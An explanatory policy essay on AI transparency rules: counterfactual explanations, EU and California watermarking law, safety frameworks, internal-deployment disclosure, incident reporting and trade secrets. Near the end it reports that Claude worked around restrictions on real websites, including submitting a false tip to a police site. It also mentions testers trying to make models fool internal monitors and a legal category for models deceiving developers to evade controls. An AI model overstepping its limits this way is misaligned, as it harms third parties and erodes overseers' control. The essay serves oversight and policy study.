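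Lawmakers could decide this case by case by requiring anyone who sells an opaque system for high-stakes decisions to build the best readable model they can on the same data and publish the accuracy of both. If the difference is negligible, the developer has little excuse for selling the opaque one. A developer might deliberately build a poor readable model, so the regulator would need the power to let someone else build one. The readable model also has to be short. A list of 900 rules can be inspected in principle, but a loan officer couldn't explain it to a customer any better than they could explain a neural network.

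### Saying what would have changed the decision

A loan applicant often wants to know what she would have to change to be approved, which is a more practical question than why the model gave her a score of 0.80. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed answering it directly in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Under their proposal, the bank searches for a small change to her details that would have reversed the decision. It might tell her that it would have approved the loan if her debts had been €6,000 lower.

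To find such a change, the bank only has to run the model repeatedly with altered inputs. The method therefore works on a neural network as well as on a scorecard, and it reveals little of the formula. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that a company might satisfy the GDPR by telling the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

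A counterfactual is also easier to check than the other explanations of an opaque model. A regulator can enter the applicant's details with €6,000 less debt and see whether the model approves her. The check requires the version of the model that made the decision, so the bank must keep that version and the data it used.

But the bank still has to choose which changes to mention. Perhaps €400 more in monthly income would also have been enough. Whether that is a smaller change than €6,000 less debt depends on how the bank weighs income against debt, and it might prefer to mention whichever sounds more reasonable. It could also find that the decision would have gone the other way if she had been ten years older. She can't act on that, but it could be the most important fact in the file because it may be evidence of age discrimination. A good rule would therefore require the bank to disclose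 two or three changes within her power and, separately, any personal characteristic, such as age or sex, that would have reversed the decision if it alone had been different.

The advice can also go out of date. If she spends a year paying off €6,000 and the bank retrains its model in that time, the new model may still reject her application. Paying off the debt may also empty her savings account, which might count against her. The bank could say how long its advice holds, or promise to honour it for a certain period.

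Language models need more care because the same prompt can produce different answers. An employer that uses one to rank CVs could submit the same CV fifty times with a man's name and fifty times with a woman's, then compare the average rankings. This test is another form of the planted-hint experiment and doesn't depend on what the model writes about its reasons. It gives good evidence of a general bias but weaker evidence about why the model ranked one applicant low on one occasion.

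Even a correct counterfactual covers only part of what Article 86 requires. It describes the score, but a loan officer may have made the final decision, and no analysis of the model can show how much weight the officer gave the score. The bank has to record what the officer saw, whether the officer could overrule the score, and what reasons the officer gave.

It should also send the applicant the data it used about her, in terms she can recognise. If the file includes a debt that belongs to someone with a similar name, she will spot the mistake faster than an interpretability researcher would, and she can have it corrected without understanding neural networks.

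## Marking AI-generated content

Before printing a photo of a collapsed bridge, a newspaper's picture editor needs to know whether an AI system made it, but she may have only the file and no one to ask. Europe and California therefore require developers to put that information into the content itself.

### Labels, signed metadata and watermarks

A visible label is the simplest mark. Anyone can read it without software, but it is easily lost when people copy or edit a picture, and anyone can add a false one.

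Metadata can hold much more. The leading standard for signing it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and works like this:

1. The image generator writes a record giving its name, the time, and whether it created or edited the picture.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, a long number that changes if even one pixel does, and adds it to the record.
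3. It signs the record with a secret key that only the company holds.
4. The picture editor's software checks the signature with a matching public key, computes the hash again and compares the two.

If everything matches, she knows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the picture since. Other programs can add signed entries, so the file may carry a history of its edits. But a signature can't show that the record was true. More often there is no record to check, because many programs and websites discard metadata when they copy or convert a file.

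A watermark is part of the content. The generator shifts the pixels or the sound very slightly, in a pattern that people don't notice but software can find. A watermark usually survives more copying than metadata does, but it holds less information, perhaps only a code identifying the developer. If a picture has both marks and loses its metadata, the editor may still be able to find the watermark. A determined person can often remove both.

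### What Article 50 and its code require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and deployers to label deepfakes. Deployers must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but doesn't specify a technique. Independent experts set out the details in a code of practice published in June 2026. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that signing is voluntary and adds no legal duties. Regulators will judge signatories by whether they follow the code, while other developers must find their own way to comply.

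Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) sets out the final terms. Because no single technique yet meets all four requirements, images, audio and video generally need two layers of marking, and the metadata must include a signature and a time stamp. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and passages under 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) need no mark. Signatories also promise to keep existing marks when users feed marked material into their systems, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry.

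Each signatory must offer a detector, normally free of charge, but with dozens of developers, a picture editor might have to try dozens of detectors. The code therefore requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through one shared detector or a readable note in the file that names the right one. Until then, she may miss a mark that is present in the picture.

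The code gives deployers three optional icons: one for fully AI-generated content, one for modified content and a basic one that links to more detail. In user tests, people noticed and understood the icons better when they included a word such as "modified". Audio needs a spoken disclaimer. The exemption for reviewed text is harder to police. A publisher must name the person responsible and document its review process, but it need not record each review, so a regulator may be unable to tell how carefully someone reviewed a text.

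### California's missing detectors

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, before many companies were ready. The news site Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Midjourney, that each had more than a million monthly users, the act's threshold at the time. They found no dedicated public detection tool from seven of the companies, and only one of the other six companies' tools recognised every image from its own company's generator. The testers also knew which tool to try, which a picture editor checking an image might not.

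Eight weeks later the governor signed SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists the changes. The act now applies to anyone whose generator is publicly accessible in California, however few people use it. It also renames the "detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool" and lets a company send users to someone else's tool if that tool can read the company's marks. This option gives companies without a tool a cheap way to comply, and could spare the picture editor some searching.

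The hidden mark must now state whether the system created or altered the content. It must also work with widely recognised standards. From January, California will require large platforms to read marks, but only those in standard formats. Without this compatibility requirement, developers could have used marks that no platform had to read, as the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, pointed out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026).

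SB 1000 also ended developers' duty to offer users a visible label. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that visible labels are the easiest way for consumers to recognise AI content. That is true, but users could choose whether to add the label, and someone trying to pass off a fake bridge collapse as real would not have added it. The group also objected to a new exception for "minor modifications", such as cropping, resizing and colour changes. Without an exception, a photo that an AI tool had only brightened would carry the same kind of mark as a fake. But cropping can also mislead, for instance by cutting the film crew out of a photo of a staged disaster.

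The penalty is still $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately. If a court counted one violation a day, a company that went a year without a tool would owe about $1.8 million. That sum is negligible for Google but could ruin a student who puts a small generator online, and the act now covers both. The signed text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, also bars anyone from continuing a lawsuit filed before the amendment over conduct that is now legal.

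The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extended the act to companies that don't build AI generators, adding duties for platforms, sites that offer models for download, and makers of cameras and phones.

| Who | EU, Article 50 | California |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Machine-readable marks on images, audio, video and text | Hidden marks on images, audio and video; a free verification tool |
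| Organisations publishing AI content | Visible labels on deepfakes and on unreviewed text about public matters | Not covered |
| Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Not covered | From 1 January 2027: find standard marks, let users inspect them, and not knowingly remove them |
| Sites offering models for download | Not covered | From 1 January 2027: not knowingly offer a generator that leaves out the marks |
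| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Not covered | From 1 January 2028: offer hidden marks on new devices, switched on by default |

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the hardest to cover because the person running one controls the software and can choose not to apply the mark. Under SB 1000, if a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has changed a model so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the model or stop using it. But the developer has no duty to look for such changes and may not know who downloaded the model.

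### How a text watermark works

California's act does not cover text, which is also the hardest type of content to mark. A copied paragraph has no pixels to adjust and no file to hold a record, so the mark has to be in the choice of words.

Most of the current research builds on a method from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each word, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" share, g, and a "red" remainder. It then makes the green words slightly more likely. After "the weather was", for example, "chilly" might be green and "cold" red. A reader sees nothing odd in either word, but anyone with the key can recreate the divisions and count the green words. For a text of T words, the test score is

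z = (green words − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

The top line is the number of green words beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom line is the typical size of a chance variation. Suppose a text has 200 words and half the vocabulary is green at each word. A human writer, who doesn't know the key, would use about 100 green words, give or take 7. A text with 130 scores 30 ÷ 7.07, or 4.2, which is very unlikely to be chance. If editing leaves 110, the score falls to 1.4. Many human texts score that high, so the mark no longer shows that the text is AI-generated.

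A partial rewrite is enough to do this. Each replaced word spoils its own result and that of the next word, whose green list depended on it. Replacing about four words in ten, scattered through the passage, would leave roughly 110 green words.

Longer texts also score higher for the same proportion of green words. At 65%, a 50-word text scores only 2.1 and an 800-word text scores 8.5, which is why the code exempts short passages. Factual writing is also difficult to mark, because a model that has begun "the capital of France is" has no good alternative to "Paris".

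### The false-alarm problem

Whoever runs the detector has to choose the score at which it flags a text. The table applies the formula to 200-word texts, assuming that the marked texts contain 130 green words on average and that nobody has edited them.

| Flag texts scoring at least | Human texts wrongly flagged, out of 10 million | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 100,000 | 98% |
| 3 | 13,500 | 90% |
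| 4 | 320 | 60% |

A threshold of 4 wrongly flags only about one human text in 31,000, but a service that checks 10 million human texts would still falsely accuse about 320 people. It would also miss two in five of the marked texts. The real number of false alarms could be higher, because the formula counts each word as separate evidence, even when a writer repeats the same phrase twenty times and each repetition gives the same result.

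### How deployed systems perform

OpenAI's own text watermark may work differently. Its detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, according to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). After someone changes a quarter of the words, it catches 17%.

Suppose 1,000 university students each submit a short answer, and 100 of them copy theirs straight from ChatGPT. The detector would flag 80 of those students and 9 of the 900 honest ones, so about one in ten flagged students would be innocent. If the 100 students had each changed a quarter of the words, it would flag 17 of them and the same 9 honest students, so about one in three flagged students would be innocent. If only 10 students had used ChatGPT, without editing, more than half of those flagged would be innocent. A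 1% false-positive rate is therefore too high for a university to punish anyone on this evidence alone.

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access to the detector first. Anthropic has gone further by marking text worldwide, not only in Europe, from models launched in the EU after 2 August, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

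United Nations University thinks Claude's watermark is probably based on a green list, although Anthropic had not published the design. Anthropic, quoted by Android Authority, says its key can only be used to estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text. The key cannot identify text from another company's model or confirm that a human wrote something, and the watermark is weaker in factual passages. Anthropic offers the detector to groups including regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, but not yet to everyone. A university could therefore check a student's essay, but the student could not repeat the test.

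Critics also complained that steering a model's word choices must make its writing worse. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the European code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for her view. Google tested its watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini answers and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure of writing quality, but a serious loss should have shown up in that many answers.

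For images, the best public evidence is Indicator's test, in which five of the six available tools missed at least some of their own company's pictures. Evidence on audio and video is thinner. OpenAI has a public tool for audio as well as images, and Indicator's survey included the audio companies ElevenLabs and Suno and the video companies HeyGen and Synthesia. But the existence of a tool is weak evidence of its accuracy. California requires companies to collect users' feedback on their tools, but it sets no minimum accuracy and does not make them publish error rates. A better rule would require each company to report, separately for images, audio and video, how many marked files its tool finds, how many it still finds after ordinary compression and conversion, and how many unmarked files it flags by mistake.

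### What a mark can prove

If a verifier finds a valid mark in a picture, that is good evidence that an AI system created or altered it. If it finds no mark, the picture may be genuine, or it may have come from an open-weight model, an older system or a developer that ignores the law, or it may have lost its mark before it was checked. Becker therefore overstated what a verifier can do by telling KQED, shortly before California's act took effect, that anyone would be able to put a file into one and determine "whether or not it is AI-generated".

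The more AI pictures still carry a readable mark when they reach her, the more an empty result should reassure her. Suppose half of 100 doubtful pictures are AI-made, and no genuine picture is marked. If 60% of the AI pictures have kept their marks, she can reject 30, and 20 of the remaining 70 (29%) are AI-made. If only 20% have kept them, she can reject 10, and 40 of the remaining 90 (44%) are AI-made, which is close to the 50% she started with. People who set out to deceive her will also avoid generators that leave marks, so the second case is probably closer to her situation.

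People can also make the opposite mistake and treat marked content as false. Axios notes that a press officer who asks Claude to tidy up or translate a human draft could get back a watermarked press release. Every fact in it may be correct. The Assembly committee also warns that an authentic picture can be marked, which would let a politician dismiss a damaging photo as AI-made. The new requirement to say whether the system created or altered a file should help, but only if people read past the first line of the result.

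Even a perfect mark does not remedy the harm that some content causes. A woman whose classmates circulate a fake nude picture of her is not much better off if everyone knows it is fake. On 2 December the EU banned AI systems that make such images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The picture editor would get more help from marks on genuine photos. If the photographer's camera had signed the picture of the bridge, she would have positive evidence of where it came from and wouldn't have to infer anything from a missing mark. California's rule for cameras and phones is a step toward this, but it applies only to devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028, and people will keep using older phones for years. Until signed photos are common, a verifier that finds nothing should display "no mark found", never "not AI". SB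 1000 lets companies choose that wording.

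## Publishing safety frameworks, test results and incidents

Outsiders depend on what an AI developer discloses about its own precautions to judge large-scale dangers, such as whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon. A watermark can show that an AI system made a picture, but it doesn't reveal dangers like these. A reporter who wants to know whether a company keeps its safety promises can compare the promises in its safety framework with the results in its system cards. Incident reports, if she can get them, describe what went wrong despite the company's precautions.

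### What the largest developers must publish

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework covering ten topics, including the abilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards the company would then apply, and how it protects model weights from theft. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill shortly before it became law, points out that the bill sets no particular standards for these topics. A company could set its danger threshold so high that none of its models would reach it for years, and it would probably still comply if it published the threshold and followed its own rules.

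New York's RAISE Act copies California's list of topics. The wording differs slightly, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' frameworks identical. New York's amending bill, *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. New York might therefore be able to reject a vague framework that California would accept.

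The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can choose another way to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. The chapter requires signatories to divide serious risks into tiers, justify the level of risk they accept, and estimate when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). Signatories send these documents, including the forecast, to the EU's AI Office and must publish summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

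| | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Published online; reviewed at least yearly | Given to the AI Office; assessed at least yearly |
| Each new model | Public summary of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers, no later than release | Full report to the AI Office before the model goes on the market |
| Changes to the framework | New text and a justification, published within 30 days of a material change | Changelog describing how and why; new text to the AI Office within five business days |
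| Use inside the company | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Description of past and expected use in the model report |

A developer in California can replace the three-month schedule for confidential summaries with another reasonable one by notifying the state in writing, but in New York the regulator has to agree to the change.

### The reasoning behind SB 53

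In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 puts part of it into law.

The report argues for disclosure because developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do and have commercial reasons to play down bad news. It compares them to oil companies. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. If ExxonMobil had been obliged to publish its internal assessments, anyone could have compared them with its public statements. The report generally favours disclosure to the public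 as well as to regulators, because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice harm. It also predicts that companies will compete on safety once outsiders can compare them.

The oil example is good evidence for making companies publish research they already have. It is weaker evidence that they will keep doing candid research under such a rule, because having to publish gives them a reason not to write down their worst findings. Bommasani and colleagues accept that disclosure is often insufficient by itself, so they recommend protecting employees who report wrongdoing and independent researchers who test models, since developers' terms of service often prohibit such tests.

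California's legislature weakened the verification provisions of SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, dropped whistleblower protections for contractors and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also exempted statements made reasonably and in good faith from the ban on misleading the public. Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement, but under SB 53 alone the reporter has to do most of the checking herself.

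### What a reader can check in a system card

Both states let a developer put its transparency report in a system card. Some of the contents are easy to check. A reporter can confirm the release date, and a researcher with access to the model can rerun any test whose questions are public. The most useful check is to list every test the company promised in its framework and see whether the card reports a result for each, which takes no technical skill.

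Outsiders can rarely check the results that matter most. Developers have good reason to keep the questions in a bioweapons test secret, and they may run the test on a version of the model without its safeguards, which nobody outside the company can obtain. Outsiders then have to rely on the company's description of its methods, which often leaves out something important.

One such omission is the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. In ten independent attempts, it will succeed at least once about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). A developer could truthfully put either figure in the card as the success rate, and a reader who didn't know the number of attempts would badly misjudge the danger. Time limits and the tools the model could use matter for the same reason.

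Cards also tend to leave out the overlap between training and test data, which none of the companies in the 2025 transparency index disclosed. Suppose 30 of a test's 100 questions were in a model's training data, and the model answers 29 of those correctly but only 35 of the other 70. It scores 64% overall, but only 50% on the questions that weren't in its training data. In a safety test, overlap can hide a danger, because a model trained to refuse the published questions may still answer similar ones that aren't in the test.

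A reader also needs to know how independent the outside testers were. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose how long outside testers had with the model, how much access they got, whether the developer paid them and whether it restricted what they could publish. SB 53 requires developers to disclose only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company could plausibly comply by naming two organisations, even if each had the model for only a weekend.

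The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warns that uneven detail in reporting can make some models look safer than others. A company that runs fifty tests and reports four failures looks worse than a rival that runs five and reports none. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring developers to report the same facts with every result: the version tested, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts, and any known overlap between the test and the training data.

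### Models used inside the company

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. Before that, its staff may use the model for months to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) warns that a faulty or compromised model with that much access could introduce security holes, distort safety research or poison the next model's training data. The paper proposes disclosures on four topics.

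| Topic | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Abilities | How the internal model relates to public ones; its scores on tests of AI research skills; the share of the company's internal AI computing that it uses |
| Use | Its tasks; how long it works without human direction; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors the model; whether testers have tried to make it fool the monitors |
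| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how the company responds to worrying behaviour |

The proposals cover any model that does such sensitive work, even if the public can use it too. Otherwise a company could avoid the disclosures by releasing the model publicly.

Developers could reasonably object that such details would help attackers and competitors. News that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might also push its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish only summaries and give the details to regulators, or to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements. Developers would report test scores with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

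Anthropic has already disclosed some information of this kind, such as its staff's reports of an average fourfold gain in productivity from its Mythos Preview model. It also let an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks attacking part of its internal monitoring, and he found several new weaknesses.

The most informative item on the list may be the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. Competitors would learn little from a single percentage. If it fell from 90% to 40% in a year, the reporter would know that the company was relying much more on AI to build AI. She would still need to know what counted as a review, since an engineer could approve a hundred changes in an hour without examining them.

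Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries cannot remove the objection that the truth may embarrass the company. Companies with the worst practices are therefore likely to disclose the least if disclosure is voluntary. California and New York already require regular summaries of the risks of internal use but don't specify which facts to include. Their regulators could use this list as a starting point.

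### Unannounced changes to safety frameworks

A reporter who compares a system card with the company's current framework may miss a promise that the company dropped from an earlier version. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often a company's own account of a revision would have alerted a reader to such a change. Zhu collected the publicly available versions of twelve developers' frameworks and any explanations the developers had published of their revisions. Seven developers had issued at least two labelled versions. For those seven, Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

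A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, for example, but renumbering a section is not. Zhu then classed each material change by what a reader would learn from the company's account alone:

- The change was announced if the account revealed that the commitment had changed and in which direction.
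- It was partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or a group containing it, but not how it had changed.
- It was silent if the account did not mention it even in that general way.

The strict rate counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not. Suppose a company makes 20 material changes and announces 7 fully, 7 partly and 6 not at all. The strict rate is (7 + 6) ÷ 20, or 65%, and the lenient rate is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%.

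The real figures were almost the same. Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of what had changed, and they contained 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%. xAI made the other four revisions, which contained 88 material changes, and published no account of any of them.

| Revision | Words in the company's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
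|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 1,971 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 291 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

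Longer accounts were not reliably more complete. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, including its reasons for loosening some of its promises, but never mentioned that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's shortest account had the best strict rate. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave out less, but eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

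Some of the unannounced changes were important. OpenAI had promised to continue enabling outside research and government access to its models. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside testing, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the change. Google DeepMind had illustrated one danger threshold with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress. It replaced this with a reference to "historical rates", which is harder to test, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

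Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and when these are counted, the share falls to 48% of all material changes. A weaker commitment may be a sensible correction to an unworkable one, and Zhu did not judge whether the frameworks had become worse overall.

Companies seem to have been less open about weakening their promises than about strengthening them. On the strict count, 70% of weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the rates were 33% and 30%, so companies mentioned both kinds of change about equally often but were vaguer about weakenings. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The people who write changelogs may be more eager to describe what they have added.

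The strict figures are also less certain than they look, because no second person has coded the data independently. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. Other runs of that model and two other Claude models performed all the reliability checks. In a sample, the two other models agreed with Zhu 94% of the time on whether a change was silent, but only 76% when they also had to separate announced from partly announced changes. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure. Using Anthropic's models to judge Anthropic's documents could also introduce bias, but there is no obvious sign of favouritism, since leaving out Anthropic lowers the overall share of weakenings from 75% to 67%.

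### Requiring a list of changes

SB 53 requires a company to justify changes to its framework, and the EU Code requires a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either requirement with a few general sentences. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed since. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made things worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

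Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline, which marks every change in the wording, would meet the requirement. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, though not for version 3.0. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions in full and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries left two of them unannounced on the strict count.

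Requiring both a list of the main changes and a redline would be better than requiring either alone. A redline shows a corrected comma as prominently as a deleted promise, so most readers need the list. But the company decides what belongs on the list, and a redline lets a suspicious reader check it for omissions. Neither would take much work, since the company's lawyers presumably compare the drafts anyway.

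The reporter could make her own redline in seconds if she had both versions, so developers should have to keep old versions online. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text while keeping the same label or address. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of a companion document on legal compliance. Its changelog describes the changes, but nobody can now check it against those texts.

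### Reporting incidents

Incidents can happen even when a company follows an excellent framework. California gives frontier developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state. New York gives them 72 hours from when they conclude that one has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

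Under the EU Code, the deadline for reporting a serious incident is 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a signatory must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A reasonable suspicion can be enough to trigger the duty to report. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a model that may have caused a serious disruption to critical infrastructure.

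The states' deadlines matter less than their definition of an incident, which covers only four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
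- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights as an incident until someone gets hurt, even if a foreign government steals the weights of the most powerful model in the world. By then the thieves may have been using the model for a year. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers and ten patients die, the developer probably doesn't have to report that either, because nobody stole the weights, the model remained under its user's control and too few people died. Most near misses are also excluded, although American aviation has a confidential system for reporting them.

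There is a reasonable argument for defining incidents narrowly at first. Bommasani and colleagues warn that overly broad criteria in other fields have buried important reports among trivial ones. They recommend starting with a few tightly defined harms, then reviewing the reports and widening the criteria where necessary. California started with a narrow definition but made less provision for revising it. A state department must recommend annual updates to the definitions of who is covered, but not to the definition of an incident. New York's regulator can recommend changes to any part of that state's law in its annual report.

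California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so the public will see very little of what the states collect. The states will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Because there are so few frontier developers, a summary detailed enough to be useful may reveal which company it is about, so regulators may have to leave out most of the detail. Members of the public can also report incidents, but neither state has to review what they send.

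### Candour and delay

These laws probably didn't require the most informative incident disclosure of the past few months. On 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

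In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The false tip fits none of the four categories. Nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign that Claude was deceiving Anthropic in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Even if the tip had qualified, New York's 72-hour reporting period would not have started in July unless Anthropic had known about the tip then, so a company that monitors its models badly can take two months to notice an incident and still report it on time.

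People might reasonably see Anthropic's decision to publish embarrassing incidents that no law required it to disclose as evidence of honesty, and its failure to notice them for weeks as evidence of poor monitoring. A reporter could therefore become more willing to believe the company's next report but less confident that it covers everything. The evidence of honesty is also limited, because Anthropic chose which cases to describe and judged their impact itself.

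Voluntary disclosure also makes it hard to compare companies. Suppose two developers each have ten such incidents. One detects eight and publishes them all, while the other detects three and publishes none. The public may conclude that the second company is safer. If customers and journalists react that way, the first company has a reason to publish less next time. A reporting duty that covered less serious incidents would weaken that incentive because rivals would have to report theirs too, though it would still favour companies that fail to look for incidents.

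Regulators could make poor monitoring more visible by asking for more dates in incident reports. The laws in California and New York require the reporting form to include the date of the incident, but not the date the developer discovered it. Without the discovery date, a regulator can't tell from the form whether the developer met the deadline. If developers reported both the discovery date and the date they told the people affected, the regulator could distinguish slow detection from slow reporting, and publish the average delays without revealing anything about the models.

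## Protecting trade secrets, privacy and security

Much of what outsiders want to know about AI models is sensitive, and developers have three legitimate reasons for withholding it: it is commercially valuable, it concerns someone's private life, or it could help someone do harm. Other details, such as an extra date on an incident form, would not help a competitor or a criminal. A developer may give all three reasons for withholding a whole document when each applies to only a few lines, so a regulator should ask for the reason line by line.

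### What each reason covers

Information is generally a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. The proportions of code, books and web pages in a developer's training data could easily qualify, but whether the developer trains on its customers' conversations hardly does, because knowing that wouldn't help a rival build a better model.

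*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, a campaign group that supports California's law, complains that the AI company xAI treats other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. The complaint has some moral force, but a company's selection of other people's material can still be a trade secret, as a customer list can.

Developers may need to withhold training data to protect people's privacy, but they can usually still describe it. A developer can say that it trained on messages from a forum for recovering addicts without exposing anyone, but it can't safely publish a sample of the messages. A public search tool could be just as harmful, because an employer could enter a job applicant's name, find it in the forum data, and infer that the applicant had been an addict. The developer could let people search only for their own names, but it would then have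 to check their identities, which would mean collecting more personal data.

The risk of misuse is the strongest reason for secrecy, but it justifies withholding the least information. It justifies keeping the questions in a bioweapons test secret, but not who ran the test or how many attempts the model had. CAIDP argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and that nobody can tell whether a developer has done this unless it discloses something about its data. A developer could disclose what kinds of material it removed and how far the model's score on dangerous questions then fell. Listing the removed papers would help people find dangerous information.

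| Item | Good reason to withhold it | What the developer could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mix of training data | Commercial value | Kinds of source; collection dates; whether it has licences |
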